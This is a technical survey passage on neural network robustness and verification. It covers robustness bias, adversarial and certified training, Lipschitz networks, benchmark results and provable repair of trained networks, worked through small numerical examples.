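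Showing that the imbalance in the training data caused the bias is harder. Naseer tested this by training ten networks on the full data and ten on data from which she had randomly deleted samples from patients with ALL until the classes were equal. The balanced networks seemed unbiased with little noise, but with more noise they began to misclassify patients with ALL while still classifying nearly all patients with AML correctly, so the bias had reversed. *UnbiasedNets* (Naseer, Prabakaran and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar experiment in which patients with AML remained easier to misclassify under noise even after balancing.

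Class sizes therefore seem to matter, but they can't be the whole explanation. Deleting 16 of 38 samples also leaves the network with much less training data. A comparison with networks trained after deleting 16 samples regardless of class would have helped separate the two effects.

The choice of noise may also contribute. Because the noise is a percentage of each reading, it changes high readings more. In the training data, the variance of the fifth gene is about 15 times as high among AML patients as among ALL patients. Naseer suggests that this could explain the network's odd response to that gene, but points out that the third gene, which varies most among ALL patients, has no similar effect.

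The heart disease network is less biased but more fragile, with a noise tolerance below 1%. It uses 13 attributes to predict whether a patient's blood vessels are narrowing. It was trained on 261 patients and classifies 86% of 42 test patients correctly. Naseer added noise to the four attributes with continuous values. The noise caused errors in both directions, but more false alarms ("no narrowing" classified as "narrowing") than missed cases. Naseer's example input was sensitive to both positive and negative noise.

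About 55% of the heart disease training data belongs to the favoured class, compared with about 70% for leukaemia, and Naseer thinks this probably explains the heart disease network's milder bias. But two networks are too few to establish that, especially since they also differ in size, accuracy and number of noisy inputs.

### UnbiasedNets

UnbiasedNets is a method for reducing robustness bias by changing the training data. It measures the bias by calculating, for each class i,

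R_i = misclassified inputs / correctly classified inputs

under noise. The bias is the largest difference between one class's R and the average R of the others. If noise causes errors on 10 of 100 inputs in one class and 25 of 100 in another, the ratios are 0.11 and 0.33 and the bias is 0.22. A score of zero does not mean that the network is robust, because a network that fails on half the inputs of every class also scores zero.

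Many methods treat a dataset as balanced if every class has the same number of samples. *UnbiasedNets* instead requires the samples of each class to be about equally dense within the region of inputs that the class occupies. A class with more varied inputs therefore needs more samples. The method has seven steps:

1. Increase the noise beyond the network's tolerance, collect counterexamples and calculate the bias.
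2. For each class, find the lowest and highest training value of every input, then widen this range by the noise tolerance.
3. Where the ranges of two classes overlap, remove the overlap. Ranges of 2 to 8 and 7 to 10, for example, become 2 to 7 and 8 to 10.
4. Use clustering to find the inputs whose values lie closest to their centre, and narrow their ranges to leave out unusual values.
5. Draw random new samples from each class's ranges, with the most for the class that had the most errors.
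6. Group similar samples within each class and keep one from each group.
7. Check that the inputs are correlated in roughly the same way as in the real data. If they aren't, generate new samples.

The developer then trains a new network on the result.

The labels are the weak point. If a new sample lies within the noise tolerance of a real one, the old network gives both the same class, which is some reason to trust the label. But step 5 draws from the whole range of every input, so it can produce combinations of values far from those of any real patient. Step 3 also keeps new samples out of the overlap between classes, where extra training data may be most useful.

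Naseer and her co-authors tested the method on the leukaemia data and on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements with three equally large classes. They compared it with four standard ways of balancing data. Two of these, SMOTE and ADASYN, create new samples based on existing ones. The table shows the average bias and standard deviation over ten runs:

| Training data | Leukaemia | Iris |
|---|---|---|
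| Original | 0.223 | 0.473 |
| Random deletion | 0.171 ± 0.07 | 0.504 ± 0.11 |
| Random duplication | 0.221 ± 0.07 | 0.806 ± 0.36 |
| SMOTE | 0.145 ± 0.08 | 0.771 ± 0.72 |
| ADASYN | 0.243 ± 0.06 | – |
| UnbiasedNets | 0.124 ± 0.05 | 0.491 ± 0.15 |

On the leukaemia data, UnbiasedNets reduced the average bias by about 45%. Its lead over SMOTE is small compared with the variation between runs and may be due to chance. On Iris, UnbiasedNets produced a slightly higher average bias than the original data did. It still did better than duplication and SMOTE, but the comparison was uneven. Those methods need classes of different sizes, so the researchers first discarded half of the Iris data to create an imbalance.

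Adding samples or removing similar ones reduced the leukaemia bias more than doing both, and removal alone worked best. The researchers still prefer doing both because they expect a network trained on very little data to do worse on new patients.

They report accuracy only as "over 90%" for every network, so the effect on accuracy is unclear. With 34 test patients, one network could misclassify up to three more patients than another while both stayed above 90%.

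The method does not yet work for images. A network trained on MNIST had a test accuracy of 98.78% but a bias of 0.84, even though the ten classes are almost equal in size. Each pixel's range across all the images of a digit is so wide that random values within those ranges don't produce realistic digits.

### Adversarial training

UnbiasedNets uses counterexamples mainly to decide how many samples each class needs. A more direct approach is to add the counterexamples themselves to the training data with the correct labels, retrain the network and verify it again, repeating until the verifier finds no more.

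Adversarial training builds the search into training itself. Instead of minimising the ordinary loss, it minimises the average over the training examples of

max loss(x + δ, y), over all changes δ of size at most e,

where y is the correct label. Finding the true maximum would take far too long, so an attack looks for a damaging change at each training step. Because the attack may miss the worst one, a network can do well in adversarial training and still have counterexamples.

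*Conv-Reluplex* reports a small test that included the verification step. An MNIST network was retrained on 100 adversarial examples and 900 original images for each of the digits 1, 3 and 6, and on 1,000 original images for each of the other digits. The Reluplex solver then found the retrained network more robust than the original, but it checked only one image each of 1, 3 and 6, and only the final, fully connected part of the network.

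Larger models and more training data make adversarial training more effective. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes research on CIFAR-10 in which accuracy under attack levels off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images fool people too. The 90% figure must be an extrapolation, since the best model in Bunzel's comparison reached only 75.28%.

Networks also tend to be most robust to the kind of attack they were trained on. *Attack logics, not outputs* (2026) tests retraining on counterexamples that break rules about which concepts a network should use. The aim is to discourage shortcuts, which are features that only happen to accompany the right answer in the training data. On deliberately biased data, one version of this method helped larger models more than ordinary adversarial retraining did. But networks retrained on a standard gradient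 attack still resisted that attack best. The new method also failed to converge in several runs with one of the networks.

Adversarial training can make robustness bias worse. According to *GF-Score* (2026), it creates large gaps in robustness between classes, and the same kinds of class tend to be the least robust. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) lists several remedies, such as giving weak classes more weight, varying the strength of the attack by class, or training for the worst class. One of them deliberately shifts robustness between similar classes, so a weak class may become more robust while a similar class becomes less robust. These remedies change how a network is trained, so they don't help check a network already in use. GF-Score measures the gaps in a trained network without retraining or attacking it.

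### Counterexamples from rendered scenes

Most adversarial examples are slight alterations of existing images. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, looked for more varied counterexamples by rendering road scenes from 14 settings, including the background, the positions of up to three cars, and the brightness. Their program places the cars, so every image comes with the correct answer.

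They trained a car detector on 1,500 rendered images. On 750 test images, it had a precision (the share of its detections that were real cars) and a recall (the share of cars it detected) of over 98%. They then collected images on which either figure fell below 75%, and compared two ways of adding 750 images to the training data. The results below are for a mixed set of counterexamples held back from training:

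| Images added | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 76.3% |
| Cropped, flipped or blurred copies | 69.9% | 81.4% |
| Counterexamples from evenly spread settings | 79.8% | 88.3% |

The test consists of images that the original network got wrong, so almost any retraining could improve the score somewhat. A network retrained with ordinary altered copies is therefore a fairer baseline than the original network, and retraining with the counterexamples gave clearly better results.

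The researchers also recorded the settings of each counterexample in an "error table" and looked for patterns. In one set of 500 counterexamples, the most common combination was a white car driving away on a forest road, with the other cars facing the camera. They concluded that the detector misses white cars in this situation. But the combination appeared only 13 times, and they don't report how often the detector handled similar scenes correctly.

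A better way to test a diagnosis is to see whether it predicts new failures. When Dreossi and colleagues concentrated on the kinds of scene highlighted in another error table, they found 329 counterexamples in 10,000 attempts. Without a diagnosis, uniform random sampling found 103 and spreading the samples evenly over the settings found 287, so the diagnosis gave a much smaller advantage over even sampling than over random sampling. *VERIFAI* (2019) makes both the error tables and the augmentation method available in a general toolkit.

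Finding counterexamples took longer each time the researchers repeated the loop. The first cycle took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26, and they stopped the fourth after more than 50. They describe this growing difficulty as an informal measure of assurance. The longer times show that failures became harder to find by random sampling, but the remaining ones could still be easy to find with a different search method.

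### Whether the loop ends

If the search uses a sound and complete verifier and the loop stops because no counterexamples remain, the final network has the property. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) examines whether the loop is certain to stop. In the paper's version, each round must correct every counterexample found so far, which ordinary retraining does not guarantee.

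Boetius and colleagues proved that the loop always ends for a linear model if the input set is a box or another bounded shape with flat sides and the verifier returns the worst counterexample each time. The worst counterexample is then always at a corner, and there are finitely many corners, so the loop eventually runs out of new ones. A similar argument works for a single ReLU unit on a box. For whole networks, the worst counterexample can be anywhere in the set and can move as the weights change. The loop may run forever if the input set is unbounded. They left open whether it always ends for bounded sets, which most properties use.

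The choice of counterexample matters even for a very simple model. Suppose the model is f(x) = t − x, the property is that f(x) is at least 0 for every x between 0 and 1, and each round picks the smallest t that corrects all the counterexamples found so far. The smallest t that satisfies the property is 1. Starting from t = 0, a verifier that returns the worst counterexample, x = 1, gives t = 1 after one round. But a verifier may return any counterexample, such as 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on, approaching 1/2. Then t takes the same values and never reaches 1/2, let alone 1.

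Boetius and colleagues did not see this problem in practice. On ACAS Xu and MNIST networks, verifiers that stopped at the first counterexample often needed more rounds than those that looked for the worst one, but they usually finished sooner because each round was faster. Using an attack first, and a verifier only when the attack found nothing, saved even more time on MNIST.

More recent work also suggests that better counterexamples can shorten the loop. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) trains networks that indicate which states of a controlled system are safe. For a pendulum, drawing counterexamples from regions already identified as unsafe led to a verified network after an average of 1,563 rounds, compared with 1,934 for uniform sampling. Some developers set a time limit, as in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time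 Control Barrier Functions* (2025), where the attempt counts as a failure if the loop reaches the limit.

### Why retraining alone gives no guarantee

Retraining uses only finitely many points, but the property covers infinitely many. Ordinary training also lowers only the average loss, so it may leave some of those points misclassified.

Correcting one point can also cause an error elsewhere. Suppose someone retrains the small network on the counterexample (0.6, 0), and the margin becomes

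m = 1 − 0.4·h1 − 1.2·h2.

At (0.6, 0), the margin rises from −0.2 to 0.04, so this point is no longer a counterexample. But at (0.45, −0.45), where h1 is 0 and h2 is 0.9, the margin falls from 0.1 to −0.08. The new network therefore lacks the property for e = 0.45, which the old network provably had.

The car detector also became less precise on earlier counterexamples. After the second cycle, the best version had a precision of 86.5% on the test counterexamples from the first cycle. After the third, the four versions that Dreossi and colleagues trained scored between 71.1% and 83.8% on the same images, even though their training data still included other counterexamples from the first cycle. Precision on the original test set stayed above 98%, so ordinary testing would have missed the decline.

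Verifying again after each change reveals such failures, along with any that the change did not fix. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) gives an example from models that predict ground movement in earthquakes. These models use decision trees instead of neural networks, but the same loop applies. One change forced the predictions to move in the right direction as one input varied. This fixed one of four properties, but verification showed that the other three still failed.

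The final check can also find counterexamples that every earlier search missed. According to *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025), small failures can survive counterexample-guided training, and they are easier to find once the verifier has divided the input set into smaller pieces. To obtain a valid proof, the method then shrinks the guaranteed region until it contains none of these failures.

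A network trained only on counterexamples may also be slow to verify. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a model for controlling a quadrotor drone was five times faster to verify when trained on the verifier's own bounds than when trained on counterexamples.

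## Training networks so that their behaviour can be proved

Adversarial training produces networks that resist attack but are often very hard to verify. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained five such networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They gave the verifier alpha,beta-CROWN 1,000 seconds per image, and it failed to prove any of the networks robust on any of the first ten images. Certified training includes a verifier's bound in the training loss, so that the network learns weights for which proofs are easy to find.

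### Training on a bound

Like adversarial training, certified training aims to lower the worst-case loss over all allowed changes to each training example. An attack may miss the worst change, so the loss it finds may be too low. Certified training instead calculates a guaranteed lower bound on the margin and uses the loss at that bound, which may be too high:

attack loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ bound loss

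With two classes, the usual loss is ln(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the margin, so a bound loss below ln 2, or about 0.69, proves that m is positive throughout the box.

Suppose training can adjust one weight w in the small network, so that

m = 1 − w·(h1 + h2),

and the property is robustness around (0, 0) with e = 0.3. With w = 1, the loss is 0.31 at the centre of the box and 0.51 in the true worst case, but the interval bound gives 0.80. The property already holds, yet the bound loss is too high to prove it.

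The largest value of h1 + h2 in the box is 0.6, so the property holds whenever w is below 1.67. Interval propagation gives an upper bound of 1.2, so it can prove the property only if w is below 0.83. Training on the interval bound therefore limits w to about half of what the property allows.

This can make the network less accurate. The point (0.6, 0) belongs to the other class, and h1 + h2 is 1.2 there, so the network classifies it correctly only if w is above 0.83. No value of w satisfies both conditions, even though every value between 0.83 and 1.67 makes the network robust around (0, 0) and correct at (0.6, 0).

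The interval proof can succeed if training also changes the first layer. Suppose one unit computes ReLU(2·x1) and the other is always off. The interval bound on the remaining unit is exactly 0.6, so the proof succeeds for any w between 0.83 and 1.67. But the network's output no longer depends on x2. At (0, 1.2) with w = 1, the original network has a margin of −0.2 and the new one has a margin of 1, so they predict different classes. Interval training favours functions with tight interval bounds, which may not be the functions that fit the data best.

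### From intervals to mixed losses

In 2018, Gowal and colleagues introduced large-scale training on interval bounds, which they called interval bound propagation (IBP). To keep training stable, they started e at 0 and increased it over hundreds of passes through the data, while gradually replacing the ordinary loss with the bound loss. In 2021, Shi and colleagues shortened this schedule by using better starting weights and extra normalisation.

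CROWN-IBP, from 2020, uses intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN's tighter linear bounds for the output. In the small network, this raises the limit on w from 0.83 to 1.11. CROWN-IBP gradually switches to intervals alone during training. Both methods produce networks that a fast, incomplete verifier can prove robust, but the networks are much less accurate on unaltered inputs.

Later methods use a training loss that is not a valid bound. SABR, published in 2023, uses an attack to find a damaging point and calculates intervals only for a smaller box near it. Suppose e = 0.3, the attack on the small network finds (0.3, 0), and the smaller box is half as wide as the full one. The smaller box then covers x1 from 0 to 0.3 and x2 from −0.15 to 0.15. Intervals for this box limit h1 + h2 to 0.9, so w can again be as high as 1.11.

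If the attack instead gets stuck at (−0.3, 0.1), where both units are off, the smaller box gives a limit of only 0.3, half the true maximum, so the training loss is too low. Any eventual proof is still sound, because a verifier still has to check the finished network on the full box.

MTL-IBP is simpler. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, define its loss as

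(1 − α)·(attack loss) + α·(bound loss),

where α is between 0 and 1. For the small network with w = 1 and α = 0.1, this is 0.54, close to the true worst-case loss of 0.51. They call a loss "expressive" if a single setting can move it continuously from the attack loss to the bound loss. SABR also qualifies, with the size of its smaller box as the setting.

De Palma and colleagues tried two other mixtures, one combining the margins and the other the logarithms of the losses. All three matched or beat more complicated methods. A loss closer to the true worst case did not necessarily give better results, so being able to adjust the balance seems to matter more than estimating the worst case accurately.

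The best value of α can be very small. Melis and colleagues varied the weight on the bound loss in their method from 0.05 down to 0.0005. As they lowered it, accuracy rose both on unaltered images and under attack. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply once the bound had too little influence.

The newest methods also use a teacher, an adversarially trained network with the same architecture as the new network (the student). *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) presents CC-Dist, which trains the student to match the values in the teacher's last hidden layer. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, trains the student to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the original. When Melis and colleagues used the same teacher for both methods, AD-CERT's certified accuracy was 3.5 percentage points higher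 on average, while CC-Dist's standard accuracy was 1.7 points higher. However, they used settings chosen for AD-CERT, and CC-Dist did better in De Palma's own tests.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Tighter bounds prove more properties of a finished network, but Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that looser bounds worked better in training. They trained the same MNIST network with different bounds and noise of 0.3. Intervals, the loosest method, gave a certified accuracy of 86.8%, compared with 70.2% for CROWN.

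Gradient-based training must be finding worse weights when it uses tighter bounds. If one method proves everything that another does, the best weights for the looser method must score at least as well under the tighter one, so with perfect optimisation the tighter method would never do worse. But a method called hBox, which is always at least as tight as intervals, reached only 83.7%.

Jovanović and colleagues propose two reasons. One is that some bounds jump. For each undecided ReLU, CROWN uses the lower line h ≥ 0 if the unit's range extends at least as far below zero as above it, and h ≥ z otherwise. If the range is −1 to 0.99, the lower limit on h is 0. A tiny change in the weights could raise the top of the range to 1.01. CROWN would then switch to h ≥ z, and the lower limit would fall to −1. The gradient does not account for this jump, because it measures only the slope before it.

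The other reason is the loss's sensitivity to changes in the weights. The slopes of the linear bounds depend on limits from earlier layers, and CROWN multiplies these slopes together as it works back through the network, so a small change in the weights can affect the loss in a complicated way. This makes it hard for gradient descent to find good weights. Interval bounds change continuously with the weights, and in a simpler way.

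These problems are hard to fix because, as Jovanović and colleagues found, modifying existing bounds to improve one property often makes another worse. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) keeps the bounds unchanged and averages the loss over small random changes to the weights, which smooths out jumps and minor dips. The method's success with tight bounds supports the view that the paradox comes from optimisation.

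How tight a bound is also depends on how the network was trained. Melis and colleagues cite work by Mao and colleagues showing that interval training makes interval bounds tighter, as in the version of the small network with ReLU(2·x1). A method that gives very loose bounds on an ordinary network may be fairly accurate on one trained with it.

### Limiting how fast the output can change

Another approach is to build a network whose output cannot change quickly. A function has Lipschitz constant K if moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than K·d. If the margin at some input is m, no change smaller than

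m / K

can alter the class. Once K is known, anyone can calculate this radius by running the network once.

Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid K. For the small network with w = 1 and L2 distance, the first layer stretches every change by √2, the ReLUs never stretch it, and the last layer stretches it by at most √2. K is therefore 2, and the guaranteed radius at (0, 0) is 0.5, which equals the true tolerance.

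The product of the layers' constants is usually much too high. Suppose one layer doubles x1 and halves x2, and the next does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, but the product of their constants is 4. Orthogonal layers avoid this problem because they preserve every length, as a rotation does. The bound for the small network is exact partly because its first layer is an orthogonal matrix multiplied by √2.

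An ordinary training step would make an orthogonal layer slightly non-orthogonal. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead uses steps that rotate the layer's matrix, computed with an approximation that needs at most five extra matrix multiplications. The accumulated error is corrected after each pass through the data. *LipNeXt* also replaces convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels, with operations that shift some of the values by one position. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson prove that a convolution on a single channel can preserve all lengths only if it shifts the values, possibly changing their sign.

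Most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million parameters. Hu and colleagues scaled theirs to between 1 and 2 billion on ImageNet and improved certified accuracy by up to 8% for L2 changes of size 1. Unlike randomised smoothing, their method gives a guarantee without sampling, but the guarantee covers only L2 changes.

SortNet, an earlier design, limits the effect of L∞ noise directly. It does unusually well on CIFAR-10 with large noise but poorly on TinyImageNet.

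Lipschitz networks also let developers explicitly set the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) does this for networks that label every pixel of an image, by adjusting a temperature that rescales the scores in the training loss. *LiST* (2026) explains that dividing the scores by a temperature τ has the same effect as multiplying the Lipschitz constant by 1/τ. A higher constant lets the network fit finer distinctions between classes, but the same margin then guarantees robustness only within a smaller radius.

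### Certified accuracy in 2026

The table gives standard accuracy (on unaltered images) and then certified accuracy, both in per cent, for three common tests with L∞ noise. The last row comes from networks described in Ladner and colleagues' competition report, and the others come from Melis and colleagues' comparison.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
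| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| SortNet | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 25.69 / 18.18 |
| CC-Dist | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 43.78 / 27.88 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
| MTL-IBP (competition networks) | 83.54 / 66.04 | 57.19 / 35.49 | 41.21 / 27.81 |

AD-CERT set new records for the certified accuracy of ReLU networks in June 2026, but the competition's MTL-IBP networks beat two of them. One has the highest certified accuracy in the table on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and a wider one reached 28.35% on TinyImageNet. AD-CERT still has the highest certified accuracy of the ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, though it is well below SortNet's.

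Careful tuning makes a large difference, which may be why a method from 2023 beat newer ones. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, point out that earlier papers usually compared a single version of each method, although every method can trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy. They tried 300 combinations of settings per method on each test and kept those that no other combination beat on both measures. Nearly all the published results were worse than the best they found. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP gained nearly 6% in standard accuracy over its best published result.

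At 8/255, progress has largely stalled. IBP's certified accuracy of 35.28% is about half a percentage point below AD-CERT's. The newer methods have mostly improved standard accuracy, and Kaulen and colleagues found that this advantage shrinks when the older methods are well tuned.

The published figures are also somewhat too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose the settings that give the best results on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues did this in their main experiments to allow comparison with earlier work. When they chose settings on separate validation data, the results on CIFAR-10 were always worse. The competition networks came from the same software library, and if their settings were chosen the same way, their figures are too high as well.

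Even networks trained for verification can take a long time to verify. The competition report covers six MTL-IBP networks with 10,000 test images each. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, alpha,beta-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 checks. The timeouts alone took more than 830 hours.

Timeouts can also make networks hard to compare. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a wider network than the one in the table had a higher standard accuracy (85.37%) but a certified accuracy of only 60.28%. The verifier timed out on 14.33% of its images, so its true robust accuracy is between 60.28% and 74.61%. For the network in the table, the range is 66.04% to 72.62%. The wider network may therefore be more robust, but nobody has proved that it is.

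Longer time limits for verification may not be worth the extra computing time. When Kaulen and colleagues reduced the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the total time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours without changing which trade-offs came out best. They argue that researchers should aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of using ever longer time limits to verify a few more images.

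### Training controllers on sets of states

Certified training also works for networks that control a machine. In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high reward. Sensor noise can give the controller a slightly wrong reading of the state and cause it to choose a bad action, which then affects every later state.

In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) train the controller on sets of states. At each step, they enclose every state within the noise limit in a zonotope, then propagate the zonotope through the network to get a set containing every action the controller might take. Training improves the action at the centre of this set and penalises the set's width, so that noise affects the controller's actions less.

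They tested this on four small control tasks, such as balancing a pendulum and flying a quadrotor drone, using controllers with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. They could verify the resulting controllers for noise up to 9 times as large as with standard training. Adversarially trained controllers did well against the attacks used in their training, but their guaranteed worst-case performance was no better than that of standard controllers.

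The new controllers were also easier for other tools to verify. On a navigation task, all four tools tested could verify the new controller, but only two could verify the standard one. CORA, which the researchers also used for training, verified the new controller in 2 seconds and the standard one in 423. Training took about 1.6 to 1.9 times as long as usual with the faster version of the method and four to five times as long with the slower one.

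The extra robustness made some controllers more cautious. The quadrotor with the most robust controller flew more slowly and took longer to reach its goal. Such controllers can do worse than standard ones when there is little or no noise.

### The cost in accuracy

It is easy to achieve robustness without accuracy, or the reverse. If w = 0, the small network has a margin of 1 everywhere, so no amount of noise changes its output, but it misclassifies every input from the other class. Certified accuracy therefore counts only inputs that are both classified correctly and proved robust.

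Whether formal analysis strengthens a network's performance therefore depends on which kind of performance is meant. The fairest evidence comes from comparing networks with the same architecture. The table shows Melis and colleagues' adversarially trained teachers and the AD-CERT students that learned from them, with all figures in per cent:

| Test | Standard accuracy: teacher, student | Accuracy under attack: teacher, student | Certified accuracy: student |
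|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43, 98.85 | 93.83, 94.64 | 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67, 79.21 | 72.41, 68.39 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55, 53.69 | 41.99, 36.69 | 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78, 40.06 | 33.16, 31.14 | 28.19 |

The students have lower standard accuracy than the teachers in every test. They also do worse under attack in every test except MNIST, so certified training usually made the networks less robust as far as attacks can measure. Its main benefit is that a verifier can prove the students robust on many images, whereas it could prove almost nothing about the teachers.

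Papers that report better accuracy from a new certified training method usually compare it with older certified methods. De Palma, whose CC-Dist improved on these, acknowledges that making a network verifiable still significantly reduces its standard performance. The MNIST result suggests that training with bounds can sometimes improve resistance to attack as well, and *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) studies mixed losses such as MTL-IBP for that purpose.

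The gap is much wider on large photographs. In 2023, De Palma and colleagues noted that the best ImageNet classifier they knew of kept 57.7% accuracy under attack with noise of 4/255. The best certified accuracy was 9.54%, for noise of only 1/255 and on a version of ImageNet with smaller images.

The loss of standard accuracy also grows with the amount of noise the network is trained to withstand. On CIFAR-10, the student's standard accuracy is about 9 percentage points below the teacher's at 2/255 and about 20 points below at 8/255. Developers should therefore find out how much noise to expect before choosing e. If the noise never exceeds 2/255, training an AD-CERT network for 8/255 instead of 2/255 would lower standard accuracy from 79% to 54% to protect against changes that never occur.

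## Repairing a trained network

A developer may have a network that works well apart from one known fault. Retraining on counterexamples can change its behaviour anywhere, and training from scratch for provability usually lowers its accuracy. Repair instead changes the existing network just enough to satisfy the violated property. As an optimisation problem, the task is to find a new network f' that minimises

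the difference between f and f', subject to f'(x) being in Y for every x in X.

In the small network with e = 0.6, h1 + h2 reaches 1.2 inside the box, so the margin m = 1 − h1 − h2 falls to −0.2. Raising the constant from 1 to just above 1.2 repairs the property, but it also changes the class of every input outside the box whose h1 + h2 lies between 1 and 1.2, however far away. For example, the point (−50, 51.1) changes class because its h1 + h2 is 1.1.

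### What counts as a small change

Shrinking both output weights by just over a sixth also works, as does changing the constant and both output weights by about 0.091 each. Changing all three numbers is the smallest edit if size means the largest single change, but raising the constant alone is the smallest if size means the sum of the changes. Yet all three edits put the class boundary at h1 + h2 = 1.2, so they have the same side effects. The size of a weight change is therefore a poor measure of how much the network's behaviour changes.

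Repairing a network over a whole region is harder in theory than verifying it there. Verification means deciding whether a counterexample exists, while repair requires deciding whether some edit to the network would leave no counterexample anywhere in the region. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) places the repair problem in the complexity class Σ2P when only a limited number of parameters may change and their allowed values form a finite grid. This class contains NP, and most experts believe it is strictly larger.

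Repair tools usually search over continuous weights and round them to the hardware's grid afterwards, which can undo the repair. A constant of 1.201 repairs the small network, but on hardware that stores numbers in steps of 0.05, the constant rounds to 1.2 and the margin at (0.6, 0) is 0. Developers therefore have to verify the rounded network as well.

### Finding the smallest edit with a verifier

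A verifier normally keeps the weights fixed and searches over inputs. *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) instead holds a list of misclassified inputs constant and searches over changes to the weights of one layer.

Suppose the listed input is (0.6, 0), where both hidden units output 0.6, and the changes to the two output weights are w1 and w2. The margin is then

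m = 1 − 0.6·(1 + w1) − 0.6·(1 + w2) = −0.2 − 0.6·w1 − 0.6·w2.

If a repair changes only the last layer, the network's outputs on a given input are linear in the changes, so linear programming can find the smallest repair. Changes to an earlier layer pass through ReLUs, but they can be treated as the inputs of a new ReLU network, which an ordinary verifier can search for a repair. Running the verifier with different limits on the size of the changes narrows down the minimum, as with noise tolerance.

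The guarantee covers only the listed inputs. If the list contains only (0.55, 0), the smallest edit moves the class boundary to h1 + h2 = 1.1, and (0.6, 0) still fails. To make a network satisfy a whole property, Goldberger and colleagues use the same loop as retraining on counterexamples, but with a minimal edit in each round. They tried this on an ACAS Xu network that violates φ8. After several days and three edits, the verifier was still checking the result, so they stopped it.

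They had more success with an MNIST network that had one hidden layer of 150 units. It contained 100 watermarks, which are images with deliberately wrong labels that let the owner recognise a copy of the network. Removing a watermark, like repairing an error, means changing the network's answer on an image. When the edit minimised the largest weight change, removing one watermark lowered the average test accuracy from 97% to 87%, and removing all 100 lowered it to 5%. When the edit minimised the sum of the changes, accuracy after removing one watermark was 94% on average but 56% in the worst case. These edits were provably minimal, but some still greatly reduced accuracy.

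*Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) extends this approach to edits in several layers.

### Separating activation patterns from weights

Editing an inner layer is difficult because each weight affects both a unit's output when the unit is on and which inputs turn it on. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) separates these effects by using two copies of the network. One copy keeps the original weights and determines which ReLUs are on. The other calculates the output using those on/off states, and only its weights change. For any fixed input, the output is then linear in the changes to one layer, so linear programming can find the smallest repair of that layer or prove that none exists.

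In the small network, both units are on at (0.6, 0). If d1 and d2 are the changes to the two weights on x1, the margin there is

m = −0.2 − 0.6·d1 − 0.6·d2,

so the smallest repair lowers both weights from 1 to just under 5/6. This repairs every point in the box where both units are on. At (0.59, 0.6), however, only the first unit is on, and the margin is still about −0.09. The repaired function also has a jump. The margin is just above 0 at (0.6, 0.6), about 0.09 higher than at this neighbouring point.

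The method repairs the whole box by using the fact that the network is linear in any region where the same units are on. The lines x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 − x2 = 0 divide the box into four such regions, each a triangle. If the margin is positive at all three corners of a triangle, it is positive throughout. The program therefore needs only 12 constraints, one for each corner of each triangle. Its solution shrinks all four first-layer weights by just over a sixth. The property now holds throughout the box, but the class boundary is again at h1 + h2 = 1.2, with the same side effects as before.

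Sotoudeh and Thakur tested repairs of listed points, lines and two-dimensional slices:

- **Points.** SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters, got 18.6% of 752 unusually difficult photographs right. The repair corrected all 752 in about eight and a half minutes and cost 5.3 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary photographs. Fine-tuning, which continues training on the new images, cost at least 13.4 points and took over an hour.
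- **Lines.** For an MNIST network with 88,010 parameters, they repaired 100 lines, each running from a clear digit to a foggy version of it. Editing the last layer took 18 seconds and lowered accuracy on clear digits by 5.9 points.
- **Slices.** For the ACAS Xu network that violates φ8, they repaired ten flat slices of the input set in 21 seconds. None of 5,466 test points that had been correct became wrong.

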